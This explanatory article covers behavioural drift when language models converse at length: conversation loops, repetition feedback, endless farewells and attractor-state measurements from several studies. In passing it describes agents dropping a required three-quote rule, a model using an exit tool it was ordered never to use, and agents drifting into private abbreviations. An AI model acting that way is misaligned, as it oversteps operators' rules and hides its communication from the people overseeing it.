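# Behavioural drift when language models converse with each other at length

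## How two language models hold a conversation, and what counts as drift

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further, so that the continuation reads as a helpful answer to a person. A second model can take the person's place, with a short program passing each model's answer to the other for hundreds of messages. The models' behaviour often changes along the way, and researchers call such changes drift. The models may repeat themselves, settle on a favourite subject, slip out of the role they started in, or write in a way that outsiders struggle to follow.

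Conversations of this kind are now part of ordinary software work. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent (a model that can act through software tools) assigns work to several teammates, which coordinate with each other as they research, debug and build in parallel. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, point to customer-service fleets and research assistants that run continuously alongside agents from other companies. They add that constant human checking would defeat the purpose of such systems by slowing them to human speed.

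### The loop

A language model retains nothing between replies, so the surrounding software sends it all the text it is to read each time. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The text usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant." The messages follow, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In an ordinary chat, a person writes the user's messages. When two models talk, someone still has to supply the first message, called the seed message, and this may be the last thing a human contributes.

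The blog post *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model* describes the usual setup, in which two models, A and B, have the same system prompt. The program gives A the seed as a user message, then passes A's reply to B, also as a user message. B never receives the seed, so its transcript begins with A's reply, as if a person had opened the conversation with it. B's reply goes back to A as the next user message. Each model therefore has its own transcript of the conversation, with its own messages labelled "assistant" and its partner's labelled "user".

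In aryaj's post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, A and B, received a seed about climbing. A remarked that climbing mixes problem-solving, movement and nerves. It asked what kind of climbing B did, at what level and with what aim, and offered to tailor its advice to the answers. B replied that it did not climb, offered to help with whichever style A liked best, and asked much the same questions back. Both behaved as developers train an assistant to behave when it meets a user, although no user was present. In another conversation, the two copies kept asking each other for the details of a job so that they could finish a career plan, until one made up an answer ("engineering") and planned around that.

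*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) explains that people constantly steer a conversation, often without noticing, while two agents talking to each other have only their written instructions to guide them. It also suggests that tuning models for human-facing use may make agents too accommodating towards each other. Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes something similar. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long, that opened with variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Some pairs invented a small task to pursue together, but that structure faded within a few turns.

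The absence of a user may not explain all of the drift. aryaj also told one model in each pair to play a human user, expecting the conversations to return to normal. But two copies of Grok, xAI's model, began with a sensible discussion of pivot tables in Excel and some turns later were exchanging bulletins in capital letters about fantasy football and video-game bosses. This is only a handful of runs, but it suggests that a model told to act like a user is a poor substitute for a person with a real task.

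A model may also be unable to tell what it is talking to. A commenter under the same post reported that the text format behind Claude labels the other party as human, and that Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models often struggle to accept that their partner is another Claude unless a system prompt explains the situation. Newer models may do better. Anthropic had models rewrite the user's side of real coding sessions and then asked the same models to pick out the human original. More capable models were more accurate, and detection of imitation text improved faster than the ability to produce it.

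A conversation between copies of one model is a self-conversation. A conversation between different models is a mixed conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use both, under the names self-play and mixed-play, and their design shows why the distinction is useful. Two models debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each system prompt assigns a side, for or against, and a neutral opening line goes in as the first user message. The self-conversations serve as the control: they show where a model ends up in the company of its own copy, so that if it ends up elsewhere with a different partner, the partner is the likely cause. ("Self-play" is also the name of a training method, which is a good reason to prefer the longer term.)

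The definition of a "turn" varies across experiments. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, count one output from each model as a single turn, so their 25 turns contain 50 messages. For Shekkizhar and colleagues, a turn is everything one agent does before it answers, which can include up to ten calls to the model. A finding that behaviour changes "around turn eight" therefore means little unless the reader knows how that study defines a turn.

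### Drift needs a baseline

Drift is a systematic change in behaviour during an interaction, measured against a stated baseline. The same transcript can show a lot of drift or none, depending on the baseline.

The cheapest comparison is with the conversation's own beginning. Maiti and colleagues convert each message into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and compute the cosine distance between two messages:

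D(s₁, s₂) = 1 − (s₁ · s₂) / (‖s₁‖ ‖s₂‖)

The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. If the distance from the seed grows, the conversation has left its subject. If the distance between consecutive messages shrinks, the two models are writing more and more alike.

Drift can also be measured against each agent's assigned role. Shekkizhar and colleagues assigned one agent to book a hotel room for a customer and another to sell it. A judge, itself a language model, then read each finished transcript and reported whether either agent had taken over its partner's role, which one, and in which message. In one case the customer's agent told the hotel's agent "I've saved that offer for you" and asked if there was anything else it could assist with. A measure of distance from the opening might well fail to detect this, because the subject is still a hotel room and the tone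 is still polite. But the results of role-based measures depend on the judge. On the same sample of conversations, the share counted as role failures ranged from 28% with one judge model to 46% with another.

Often the most interesting question is how the model would have behaved with a person. Nobody can observe that for the very same conversation, so researchers use a stand-in. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, let a second model, GPT-4.1, read the same history together with the user's original goal. At turn t the model under test assigns a probability qₜ(y) to each possible continuation y, and GPT-4.1 assigns pₜ(y). The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

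Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) · log( qₜ(y) / pₜ(y) )

The sum runs over all continuations, and Dₜ is zero only if the two models agree completely. In these experiments, where models mostly played customers of a shop or an airline, Dₜ stayed around a level that differed by model instead of rising without limit. A reminder of the goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B.

The result counts against the idea that long conversations must decay, but a high and steady Dₜ may show only that two models write differently, as they would have done at the first turn. Only the change in Dₜ is evidence about drift. The more tightly controlled of the two tasks also lasted just eight turns, so it doesn't show what happens at turn thirty or three hundred.

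The remaining baseline is ordinary human language. It matters most for agents trained with rewards for completing tasks through messages, because their messages can move away from the form or meaning of the language they started with (language drift).

### Four routes to a change in behaviour

Suppose a small company assigns two agents to plan the purchase of twenty laptops. One looks for suppliers. The other enforces a budget of $900 per laptop and has instructions to insist on three quotes. Some weeks later, the company finds that it paid $1,100 per laptop based on a single quote. This could have happened in at least four ways, which require different fixes.

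The change may have come from the growing context. If the budget agent's system prompt runs to 200 words and each message to 150, then after thirty messages the operator's instructions make up about 4% of what the agent reads, and the two agents wrote nearly all the rest. A model's next words depend on everything in its context window, so thirty messages of growing enthusiasm for a better screen strongly influence what it writes. This is in-context drift, in which the text changes but the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) do not. In a fresh conversation with the same instructions, the budget agent objects to $1,100 again.

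Stored memory is harder to clear, because many agents save notes that they load in later sessions. In *Emergence World*, a simulated town in which agents lived for 15 days, each agent had an automatic record of events, a diary that it wrote and reread, and a file on every other agent with entries for trust and past conflicts. If the budget agent has noted that a certain supplier is reliable and further quotes are a waste of time, it will start next month's session with an empty conversation, read the note, and ask for only one quote. Restarting the agent won't remove the note, so someone has to find it and delete or correct it.

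In a chain, text passes from model to model and each sees only the latest version, as in the children's game of whispers. Suppose the two agents keep no history and pass a purchase brief back and forth, each rewriting it. "Under $900, three quotes" becomes "around $900, with quotes", and then "good laptops, quote attached". By then neither agent has the original, even though they never had a long conversation. The experiment by Maiti and colleagues comes close to this. It used plain files to connect two base models, which continue text and have had no training as assistants, and gave them no system prompt. Each model read only what the other had just written, at most 50 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so neither could see the seed sentence after the first step. Keeping the original brief in front of both agents would guard against this kind of loss but would do little about a misleading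 note.

Finally, the weights may change. If the company keeps updating the agents' weights and rewards them for every completed purchase, then after thousands of purchases the budget agent may approve every request, or the two agents may negotiate in abbreviations that only they use. This behaviour will persist in a new conversation with no notes and the full original brief, so the company would have to retrain the agents or go back to an older version to remove it.

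In practice, the routes mix. Akkil and colleagues found that agents running on the same model behaved differently in a town of mixed models than in a town where every agent ran on that model. Since these agents' own model was the same in both towns, this suggests the difference came from what they read and remembered. But the study ran only one town of each composition, and all the towns received live news and weather, so some of the difference could be chance.

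### What drift is not

Chance variation is what is most often mistaken for drift. Models pick their words partly at random, so two conversations from the same seed will differ even if nothing systematic is going on. Repeating the conversations helps separate chance from drift. Ko and Geiping reran selected self-conversations three times with different random starting values and found that they ended in similar places. They also replaced the "for" and "against" roles with neutral ones, in case the debate format was producing the pattern, and the models still diverged. By contrast, aryaj recorded a conversation in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 suddenly announced that it had been the human all along, but had seen this only once. It remains an anecdote until it recurs, and the text labels may explain it.

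A deliberate change of topic does not count as drift either. Two agents that agree on a price and move on to delivery dates are doing their job, although their distance from the seed message grows just as it would if they had wandered off. In such cases, it is better to measure drift against the agents' goal than against the opening message. Even with a stated goal, drift can be hard to distinguish from following instructions. In the eight-turn task from *Drift No More?*, models had to keep to three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while later messages asked for something more conversational, with personal anecdotes. A model that became less formal might have lost track of its original instructions or might have been following the most recent ones.

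Drift is also distinct from model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when developers train new models on text that older models wrote. Model collapse happens across generations of models and requires no conversation. The two can be connected, however, because developers also train models on conversations between models, and any drift in those conversations becomes part of the training data. *TurnWise* (2026) describes producing artificial dialogues by having a language model play the user, a practice it calls self-talk. It also proposes generating each user message independently and then combining the messages into a conversation, and gives avoiding conversational drift as one reason.

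## Repetition and loss of content

Two models that talk for long enough often end up sending each other the same few sentences. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 started out discussing climbing and were eventually repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other word for word.

Degradation, in this sense, is a fall in the information that each turn adds to the turns before it. Information theory measures information as surprise. A message that had probability p, given everything its reader had already seen, carries −log₂ p bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a sentence that the reader could have predicted word for word carries almost none. A string of random letters is very surprising but meaningless, so researchers also have to check that the text still makes sense.

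The two agents buying laptops can agree without the conversation degrading, because the message in which the budget agent accepts a supplier adds new information. They can also discuss laptops for a hundred messages, as long as the messages contain new prices or objections. Once they have placed the order, they can end with a brief thank-you, even though it contains little information. But if they are still confirming the order thirty messages later, the conversation has degraded.

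### How a phrase takes over

Language models learn repetition from human writing. An article that has mentioned a crater four times will probably mention it again. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model trained to predict such text learns this pattern and extends it to whole sentences, which people rarely repeat back to back.

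When Yan and colleagues repeated the sentence "Answer is A" several times in the context of a small LLaMA model, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating a sentence raised its probability in every model they tried, up to 65 billion parameters, even when the sentence was made of random words. The effect was stronger in larger models.

An earlier paper, *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), described the same feedback in a model of 750 million parameters. A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, and further copies raised it again until it levelled off. The probability rose fastest for sentences that were likely to begin with, which should make an assistant's stock phrases good candidates for a loop.

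Models in a conversation reinforce each other's repetition. When model A writes a phrase, model B becomes more likely to write it too. Once B does, the phrase appears twice in A's transcript, which makes A even more likely to use it again.

Suppose a phrase has a 3% chance of appearing in any message, and each appearance triples its odds (the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't). The tripling is an invented figure, but the shape of the result doesn't depend much on it.

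| Earlier appearances | Chance in the next message | Information if it appears | Average wait for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5.1 bits | 33 messages |
| 1 | 8% | 3.6 bits | 12 messages |
| 2 | 22% | 2.2 bits | 4.6 messages |
| 3 | 46% | 1.1 bits | 2.2 messages |
| 4 | 71% | 0.5 bits | 1.4 messages |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2 bits | 1.1 messages |
| 6 | 96% | 0.1 bits | 1.0 messages |

The phrase appears for the second time about twelve messages after the first, but it goes from its third appearance to its sixth in fewer than five messages. A reader of the transcript would see a long ordinary stretch and then an abrupt loop, although the same rule applied throughout. If the partner were a person who never used the phrase, only half the messages could add a copy, so the repetition would take twice as long to build up. The person would probably also have changed the subject by then.

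Repetition also depends on how the program picks each token. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports strong self-reinforcement when the program always picks the most likely next token, and much less when it picks partly at random. Xu and colleagues suggest that random choice sometimes interrupts the repetition, and also produces less likely sentences, which reinforce themselves less. Random choice is only a partial remedy, as the next experiment shows.

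### Fifty conversations between two base models

In an experiment published in December 2025, Maiti and colleagues connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 (12 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 2 13B, through plain text files. Both models' words were sampled partly at random. The 50 conversations opened with sentences taken in equal numbers from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o. The researchers read the conversations and judged that 35 of them fell into a repetitive loop within 25 turns.

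One conversation began with a remark about train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. A model soon wrote that it liked to go to the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office, the local library and the local bank.

To detect such loops automatically, the researchers measured the distance between consecutive messages in four ways. Cosine distance, which compares meanings, gave the clearest signal. Jaccard distance, which compares vocabularies, is one minus the fraction of the distinct words in two messages that appear in both. "I like to go to the local bank" and "I like to go to the local library" share six of their eight distinct words, so their distance is 0.25. The third measure counted short sequences of words that the messages shared, and the fourth, the change in a coherence score, was less steady. If a distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in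 a row, the program marked the conversation as converged. The researchers chose the cutoffs using runs they had labelled by hand, so the program's results do not independently confirm those labels.

Some conversations collapsed suddenly around one repeated phrase, while others slid into repetition gradually. The onset ranged from the early turns to the last few. Maiti and colleagues don't say how many conversations were of each kind or what made the difference. The feedback in the table could explain a sudden collapse if it happened within single messages. Each of these models read only its partner's latest message, so copies of a phrase could not build up over many turns, but they could build up inside one message. After five sentences that begin "I like to go to the local", a model is likely to write a sixth.

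The figure of 35 in 50 is a poor guide to how often agents would loop in 2026. A base model given a list will naturally continue it, and these two had no task to return to. The 50-token limit also cut many messages off mid-sentence. The experiment does show that two separately trained models can keep each other in a loop.

Later training can make loops more or less common. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* also covers successive training snapshots of OLMo, an open model, with five conversations between copies of the model at each snapshot. After 6,000 steps of training on example answers, all five conversations ended up repeating empty assistant phrases word for word. After a further stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, the copies wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story with a plot that advanced. The difference is large, although five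 conversations per snapshot is a small sample.

Repetition also persists in some speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) includes an informal check of nine models on long inputs, in which seven eventually repeated themselves. One of the other two, LLaMA-Omni2, remained stable for 60 turns. Each model had a single run under its own conditions, so these results do not establish a general failure rate.

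### More words, but few new ideas

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on newer models, which looked for a less obvious kind of degradation. The researchers put three copies of a model into a conversation with no topic, task or roles. Each copy had a record of recent messages and a searchable memory of older ones. They tested GPT-5.6-Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, with three runs of 1,000 rounds for each model.

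The vocabulary kept growing to the end, but the meaning changed little. Over the last 500 rounds, the average cosine distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192. That alone does not show a loss of content, because a conversation that stays on a rich topic would also remain close to its start. Kong and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which estimates how broad and evenly spread the meanings in a text are. It fell by 0.020 between the early and late rounds, a real but very small decline. In a separate comparison, Reddit discussions matched for topic and length scored 0.313 higher than the models' conversations. The models' range therefore seems to have been narrow from early on and then shrunk slightly.

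The researchers tried thirteen remedies, including longer messages, an explicit request for diversity, a mixture of models and random disturbances every thirty rounds. None reliably widened the range of meanings. Raising the randomness of word choice from zero to a very high setting gave Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36 times the vocabulary, but its distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse produced different nonsense in each run. But most of these tests had only three runs per condition, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

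A single copy reading its own output showed the same early movement and later slowing, so the narrowing doesn't require a partner, though an echoing partner can speed up a loop. The narrowing also doesn't seem to come mainly from a tendency to comply. It continued when Kong and colleagues altered one model's internal activity in a way that cut that tendency by 58%.

They then looked inside Llama 3 8B for the copying that the feedback account predicts. The model has components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote whatever followed it. These heads grew more active as the conversation went on. In 759 cases where they promoted a token, that token was the model's top prediction 61% of the time. This fits the account well, but it comes from one small model and does not show that the narrowing would stop without these heads.

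The main limitation in applying these findings to working agents is that nothing useful entered the conversations from outside. Two coding agents would also read error messages and test results that neither of them wrote. Random disturbances did not help in the experiment, but a failed test, unlike random text, contains information about the agent's task. Ko and Geiping also found that different models' debates settled into different regions (attractor states), so the newer results don't point to one common loop.

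### Goodbyes that do not end

Sometimes both models write that the conversation is over and then carry on. Zhang's *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a weekend of experiments in which pairs of Claude models held conversations that opened with "Hello there". Two copies of Sonnet 4.5 soon agreed to stop, with one writing "I'm going to truly stop responding now", but they continued saying farewell for dozens of exchanges. Their messages shrank from paragraphs to single words, then to thumbs-up emojis, and finally to the text "[No response]". One copy pointed out that it had just replied to a non-response.

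Two copies of Sonnet 4 repeated "Understood. I'll leave it there" almost verbatim for dozens of turns. Opus 4.6 was more resistant. In one run, its copies argued for over twenty exchanges about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, with real objections and replies, before they too began saying goodbye. Some of its last messages consisted of invisible characters. These are anecdotes from one person's runs, but *models have some pretty funny attractor states* contains similar cases. Two copies of OLMo wished each other calm harbours, kind tides and guiding stars in slightly different words each time. A measure of shared vocabulary might miss that loop because the messages repeat the same content without repeating the exact wording.

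The models can't stop mainly because of the loop that runs their conversation. Zhang's program continues until a person interrupts it, so neither model can end the conversation by saying goodbye. In an ordinary chat, a polite reply to a farewell does no harm, because the user closes the window. Sending empty messages doesn't end the loop either. When two copies of Opus 4.5 did this, the program delivered the messages, and eventually one copy remarked on the silence and the talking resumed.

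The models' training still affects what they do with the turns they are forced to take. Zhang draws a similar distinction between the program, which requires a reply, and trained habits such as politeness, which shape it. A direct test would give both models a permitted way to end the conversation without bad consequences. Zhang added exit tools to some runs, but one came with an order never to use it, and the others supposedly killed puppies, cost $10,000 or sent an intern running across the office. Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool once, and no model used the harmful ones. These results provide little evidence about whether models would use an ordinary exit. An operator could also avoid the problem by having the program stop after two empty or nearly identical messages.

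### A model that changed the subject

Some models interrupt an exchange that is becoming repetitive. The blog post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* compares two conversations. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, discussed the nature of consciousness throughout. Each praised the other's last metaphor and added a grander one, in sentences that were new but contributed less and less. Eventually they were describing the universe as "giggling at its own reflection".

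The second conversation, between two copies of Sonnet 4.5, followed much the same course for seven messages. In the eighth, one copy wrote that there was "something almost too comfortable about it" and proposed writing a story about something other than themselves. They wrote the story together over several messages, agreed that it was finished, and then sent shorter and shorter messages until they were exchanging single dots.

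The blogger regenerated the eighth message twice with the model's written reasoning switched on, and both times the copies moved on to joint storytelling. With the reasoning off, they did so more slowly, and in only two of three attempts. In the other, they kept escalating, declared that they had been conscious together, and then wound down.

The evidence is a handful of runs, all branching from one conversation, and the comparison with Sonnet 4 also changed the partner and the opening. In a check reported in the comments, the blogger let Kimi K2 write the eighth message instead, and it also proposed a change. The preceding seven messages may therefore have prompted the interruption as much as anything particular to Sonnet 4.5. That conversation went through a series of word games and ended with Sonnet sending palindromes and Kimi repeating each one.

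The blogger suggests that coding tasks, where repeating a failed approach doesn't work, or training against flattery may have taught Sonnet 4.5 to change course. Nobody has tested either idea. Any such habit doesn't always get the model out of a loop, since Zhang's copies of Sonnet 4.5 also recognised that their exchange had become pointless but kept saying goodbye.

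## Attractor states and how they are measured

Some conversations between language models seem to get stuck in a pattern, such as endless goodbyes, lists of local shops or exchanges of single dots. Researchers often call such a pattern an attractor state. The term comes from the study of dynamical systems, in which a rule determines the next state from the present one.

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. That resting place is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it make up its basin of attraction. A marble can also balance on top of an upturned bowl, but the top is not an attractor because the slightest push sends the marble away for good. MathWorld's *Attractor* gives a standard definition of an attractor as a set of states that the system does not leave once inside, and that neighbouring states approach over time. Several other definitions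 exist, and Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on which was the most useful.

An attractor can be a single state (a fixed point), a cycle or a bounded region. A pendulum clock returns to the same regular swing after a small knock, so its attractor is a cycle. The temperature of a room with a thermostat and a draughty door never settles on one value, but it stays in a bounded region, within a degree or two of the setting.

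### A rule for settling down

Suppose two models answer each other, and the length of each message depends only on the length of the one before:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

Here x(t) is the number of words in message t. With a = 0.5 and b = 60, each reply is half as long as the message it answers, plus 60 words. A conversation that opens with a 400-word message continues with replies of 260, 190 and 155 words. One that opens with 20 words continues with 70, 95 and 108. In both, message length approaches 120 words, the length at which a reply is as long as the message it answers.

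In general, the fixed point is x* = b / (1 − a), and each step multiplies the distance from it by a:

x(t) − x* = aᵗ · (x(0) − x*)

The fixed point attracts other values only if a lies between −1 and 1. In the table, every conversation opens with 200 words, and every rule except the one with a = 1 has its fixed point at 120.

| a | b | Length of the first five messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
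| 0.5 | 60 | 200, 160, 140, 130, 125 | Settles quickly |
| 0.95 | 6 | 200, 196, 192, 189, 185 | Settles slowly |
| 1 | 6 | 200, 206, 212, 218, 224 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | −24 | 200, 216, 235, 258, 286 | Moves away ever faster |
| −0.5 | 180 | 200, 80, 140, 110, 125 | Settles while swinging |
| −1 | 240 | 200, 40, 200, 40, 200 | Alternates for ever |

The alternation in the last row is a cycle but not an attractor, because a conversation that opened with 150 words would alternate between 150 and 90 instead. A cycle that conversations approach from other starting points needs a more complicated rule.

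Real replies also vary by chance, so the attractor is a region rather than a single point, and a weaker pull makes the region wider. If each message in the first row varied randomly by about 20 words, the lengths would stay mostly within about 23 words of 120 instead of settling there exactly. With a = 0.95, the same randomness would produce a band nearly three times as wide.

The state of a real conversation is its whole text, which grows with every message, so it never returns to an earlier state. Researchers therefore track a few measurements of the text, such as its length or its embedding. To call a region of those measurements an attractor, they would need to show that conversations with different openings move into it, stay there, and return if disturbed. They would also need long enough runs. With a = 0.95, 36% of the original distance remains after 20 messages, so it would be hard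 to tell whether the conversation was settling or still moving elsewhere.

### Fifty rounds of the telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, estimated attractors with a rule of this kind. They gave a model a text written by a person and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it for a new one, or continue it. They then passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The 20 starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They tested six models and ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, which made 1,800 chains.

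Software scored every text for toxicity (how likely it was to be rude or disrespectful), positivity (from −1 to 1), difficulty (roughly, the years of schooling a reader needs) and length. One starting text was a furious message to a former friend about the Vietnam War. GPT-3.5's 50th rephrasing still ended the friendship, though more calmly. Its 50th text in the inspiration task was an essay on authentic human connection, and its 50th in the continuation task was a tribute to a dead person whose "laughter and light will always be a beacon of hope".

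For each model, task and property, the researchers fitted a straight line through the scores at the two ends of the chains:

final score = I + s · initial score

This is the same rule as before, applied to a whole 50-step chain instead of a single message. The attractor's position is I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. If the line for positivity has intercept I = 0.4 and slope s = 0.2, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. On average, a very negative text, at −0.9, ends up at 0.22, and a very positive one, at 0.9, ends up at 0.58. The gap between them shrinks from 1.8 to 0.36.

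Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest. On the 0-to-1 strength scale, the difference was probably between 0.22 and 0.42. This makes sense, because a model told to preserve the meaning of the previous text has little room to drift towards what it tends to write. To check this explanation, Perez and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom strengthened the attraction for every property except length. A conversation with no task is more like continuation than rephrasing, so it should also drift strongly towards what the model tends to write.

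Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to almost nothing. Comparisons between base models and their assistant versions suggest that later training strengthened this attraction.

The line had a slope between −1 and 1 in every case, so by this definition every combination had an attractor. The definition is lenient, since even a slope of 0.95 would meet it. The strength measures only how much the final text depends on the starting text, not whether the final texts resemble each other. For the two Llama models, the positivity of the final texts fell into two clusters, one higher and one lower. A single line through such data can place the "attractor" between the clusters, where there are few texts.

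Estimates from lines fitted to the first ten steps roughly predicted where the texts would be after fifty. Judging a model by one reply could be misleading. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama was much less toxic after nine. When the two models took turns in a chain, the attractor often lay between those each model had on its own.

### Two paraphrases that take turns

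Repeated paraphrasing can also end in a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row and found that each version closely resembled the one two steps earlier. GPT-4o mini, for example, alternated between writing that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection".

The researchers compared versions by edit distance, which counts the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. The score for the cycle is 1 minus the average distance between texts two steps apart, so a score of 1 means the text repeats exactly every two steps. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A more elaborate prompt that demanded varied grammar lowered GPT-4o mini's score on longer texts from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, texts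 two steps apart differed by only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

The cycle probably arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the instruction to reword prevents the model from returning the same text. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Neither switching between four models nor editing 5% of the text after each round broke the cycle, although swapping words lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62. This is one of the few tests in which researchers repeatedly pushed a system away from its supposed attractor, and the system mostly returned to it.

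However, the main experiment made cycles more likely because it always carried forward the most probable of ten candidates. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found no such alternation in a similar loop. With repeated paraphrasing, the text moved into one stable region and stayed there. The two results are compatible because Tacheny used embeddings to compare meanings, and two paraphrases of the same sentence mean nearly the same thing. A loop can therefore cycle between wordings while its meaning stays at a fixed point. When the model was told to negate the text instead, Tacheny found no stable region. So whether a loop has an attractor depends on the instruction as well as the model, and the kind of attractor depends on what the researcher measures.

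### Seven models in debate

These loops all transform a text, while a conversation also adds to one. Ko and Geiping's debates are closer to ordinary conversation. The researchers paired seven models, most of them small and inexpensive, to debate subjects from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. They also ran Claude Opus 4.5 with a copy of itself, but for only ten turns because of the cost. They were looking for a region that each model reaches whatever the topic, which is a broader pattern than the best-known example, in which copies of Claude drift into spiritual talk.

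Researchers turned each message into an embedding of 384 numbers. Messages on the same topic, such as zoos, tend to have similar embeddings, so they subtracted the topic's average embedding from that of each message. The result, called a topic-centred embedding, mostly reflects who wrote the message and how. In self-conversations, the models' embeddings started close together and then moved apart, each model's towards its own region.

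To measure how distinct the regions were, they took the last message of each self-conversation as its endpoint. The spread W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their centre. For another model B, d²(A,B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The basin separation score compares A's nearest rival with A's own spread:

S(A) = min over B of d²(A,B) / W(A)

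Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation, and all eight models pass. But they could not have failed. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the two spreads plus the squared distance between the centres:

d²(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between centres)²

Dividing by W(A) therefore gives at least 1, and two identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Subtracting both spreads gives a fairer test. The third column of the table shows the squared distance between the centres as a multiple of the model's own spread. With 20 topics, chance alone would make this about 0.1.

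| Model | Separation score | Centre distance (squared) ÷ own spread | Change in spread across topics, first to last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1.09 | −40% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | −13% |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.07 | +49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.55 | −37% |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.71 | +159% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.62 | +31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.32 | +48% |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.31 | +51% |

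The models differ, but their regions overlap a good deal, especially those of Grok and Nemotron. The paper also reports a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of only 0.07, which also suggests overlap, although it was far more than chance would produce.

The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the word "attractor". If conversations on different topics were moving into one region, their endpoints should get closer together. The endpoints got closer for three models but spread out for the other five. The conversations were also still moving away from their opening subject at turn 20, so they may not have settled.

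Other checks support the finding that the models have distinct tendencies. The pattern held with neutral roles and across repeated runs, and a different embedding model produced similar results. But the models with neutral roles still discussed the same controversial topics, so the regions may be specific to debates.

### Which model moves which

Ko and Geiping compared where each model ended up in mixed conversations with where it ended up when talking to a copy of itself. For example, if the endpoints were placed on a line, model A might end at 0 and model B at 10 in self-conversations on some topic. When they talk to each other, A might end at 2 and B at 5.

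- Pair contraction is the share of the original gap that disappears. The gap shrinks from 10 to 3, so contraction is 70%.
- Partnerward pull is how far a model moves towards its partner's usual endpoint, as a share of the whole distance. It is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B.
- Dominance is the difference between the two pulls. A dominates B by 0.3.

With embeddings, the same calculation uses the model's movement along the line between the two self-conversation endpoints. If s is a model's endpoint with its own copy and m its endpoint with the partner, then

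pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Contraction averaged 23.6%, so the models usually became more alike but remained distinct. It ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini Flash.

Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. Haiku dominated Nemotron by 0.54, GPT-4o mini by 0.51, Gemini Flash by 0.48 and Grok by 0.26. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano's place at the bottom of the ranking is based only on conversations with one other model, GPT-4o mini.

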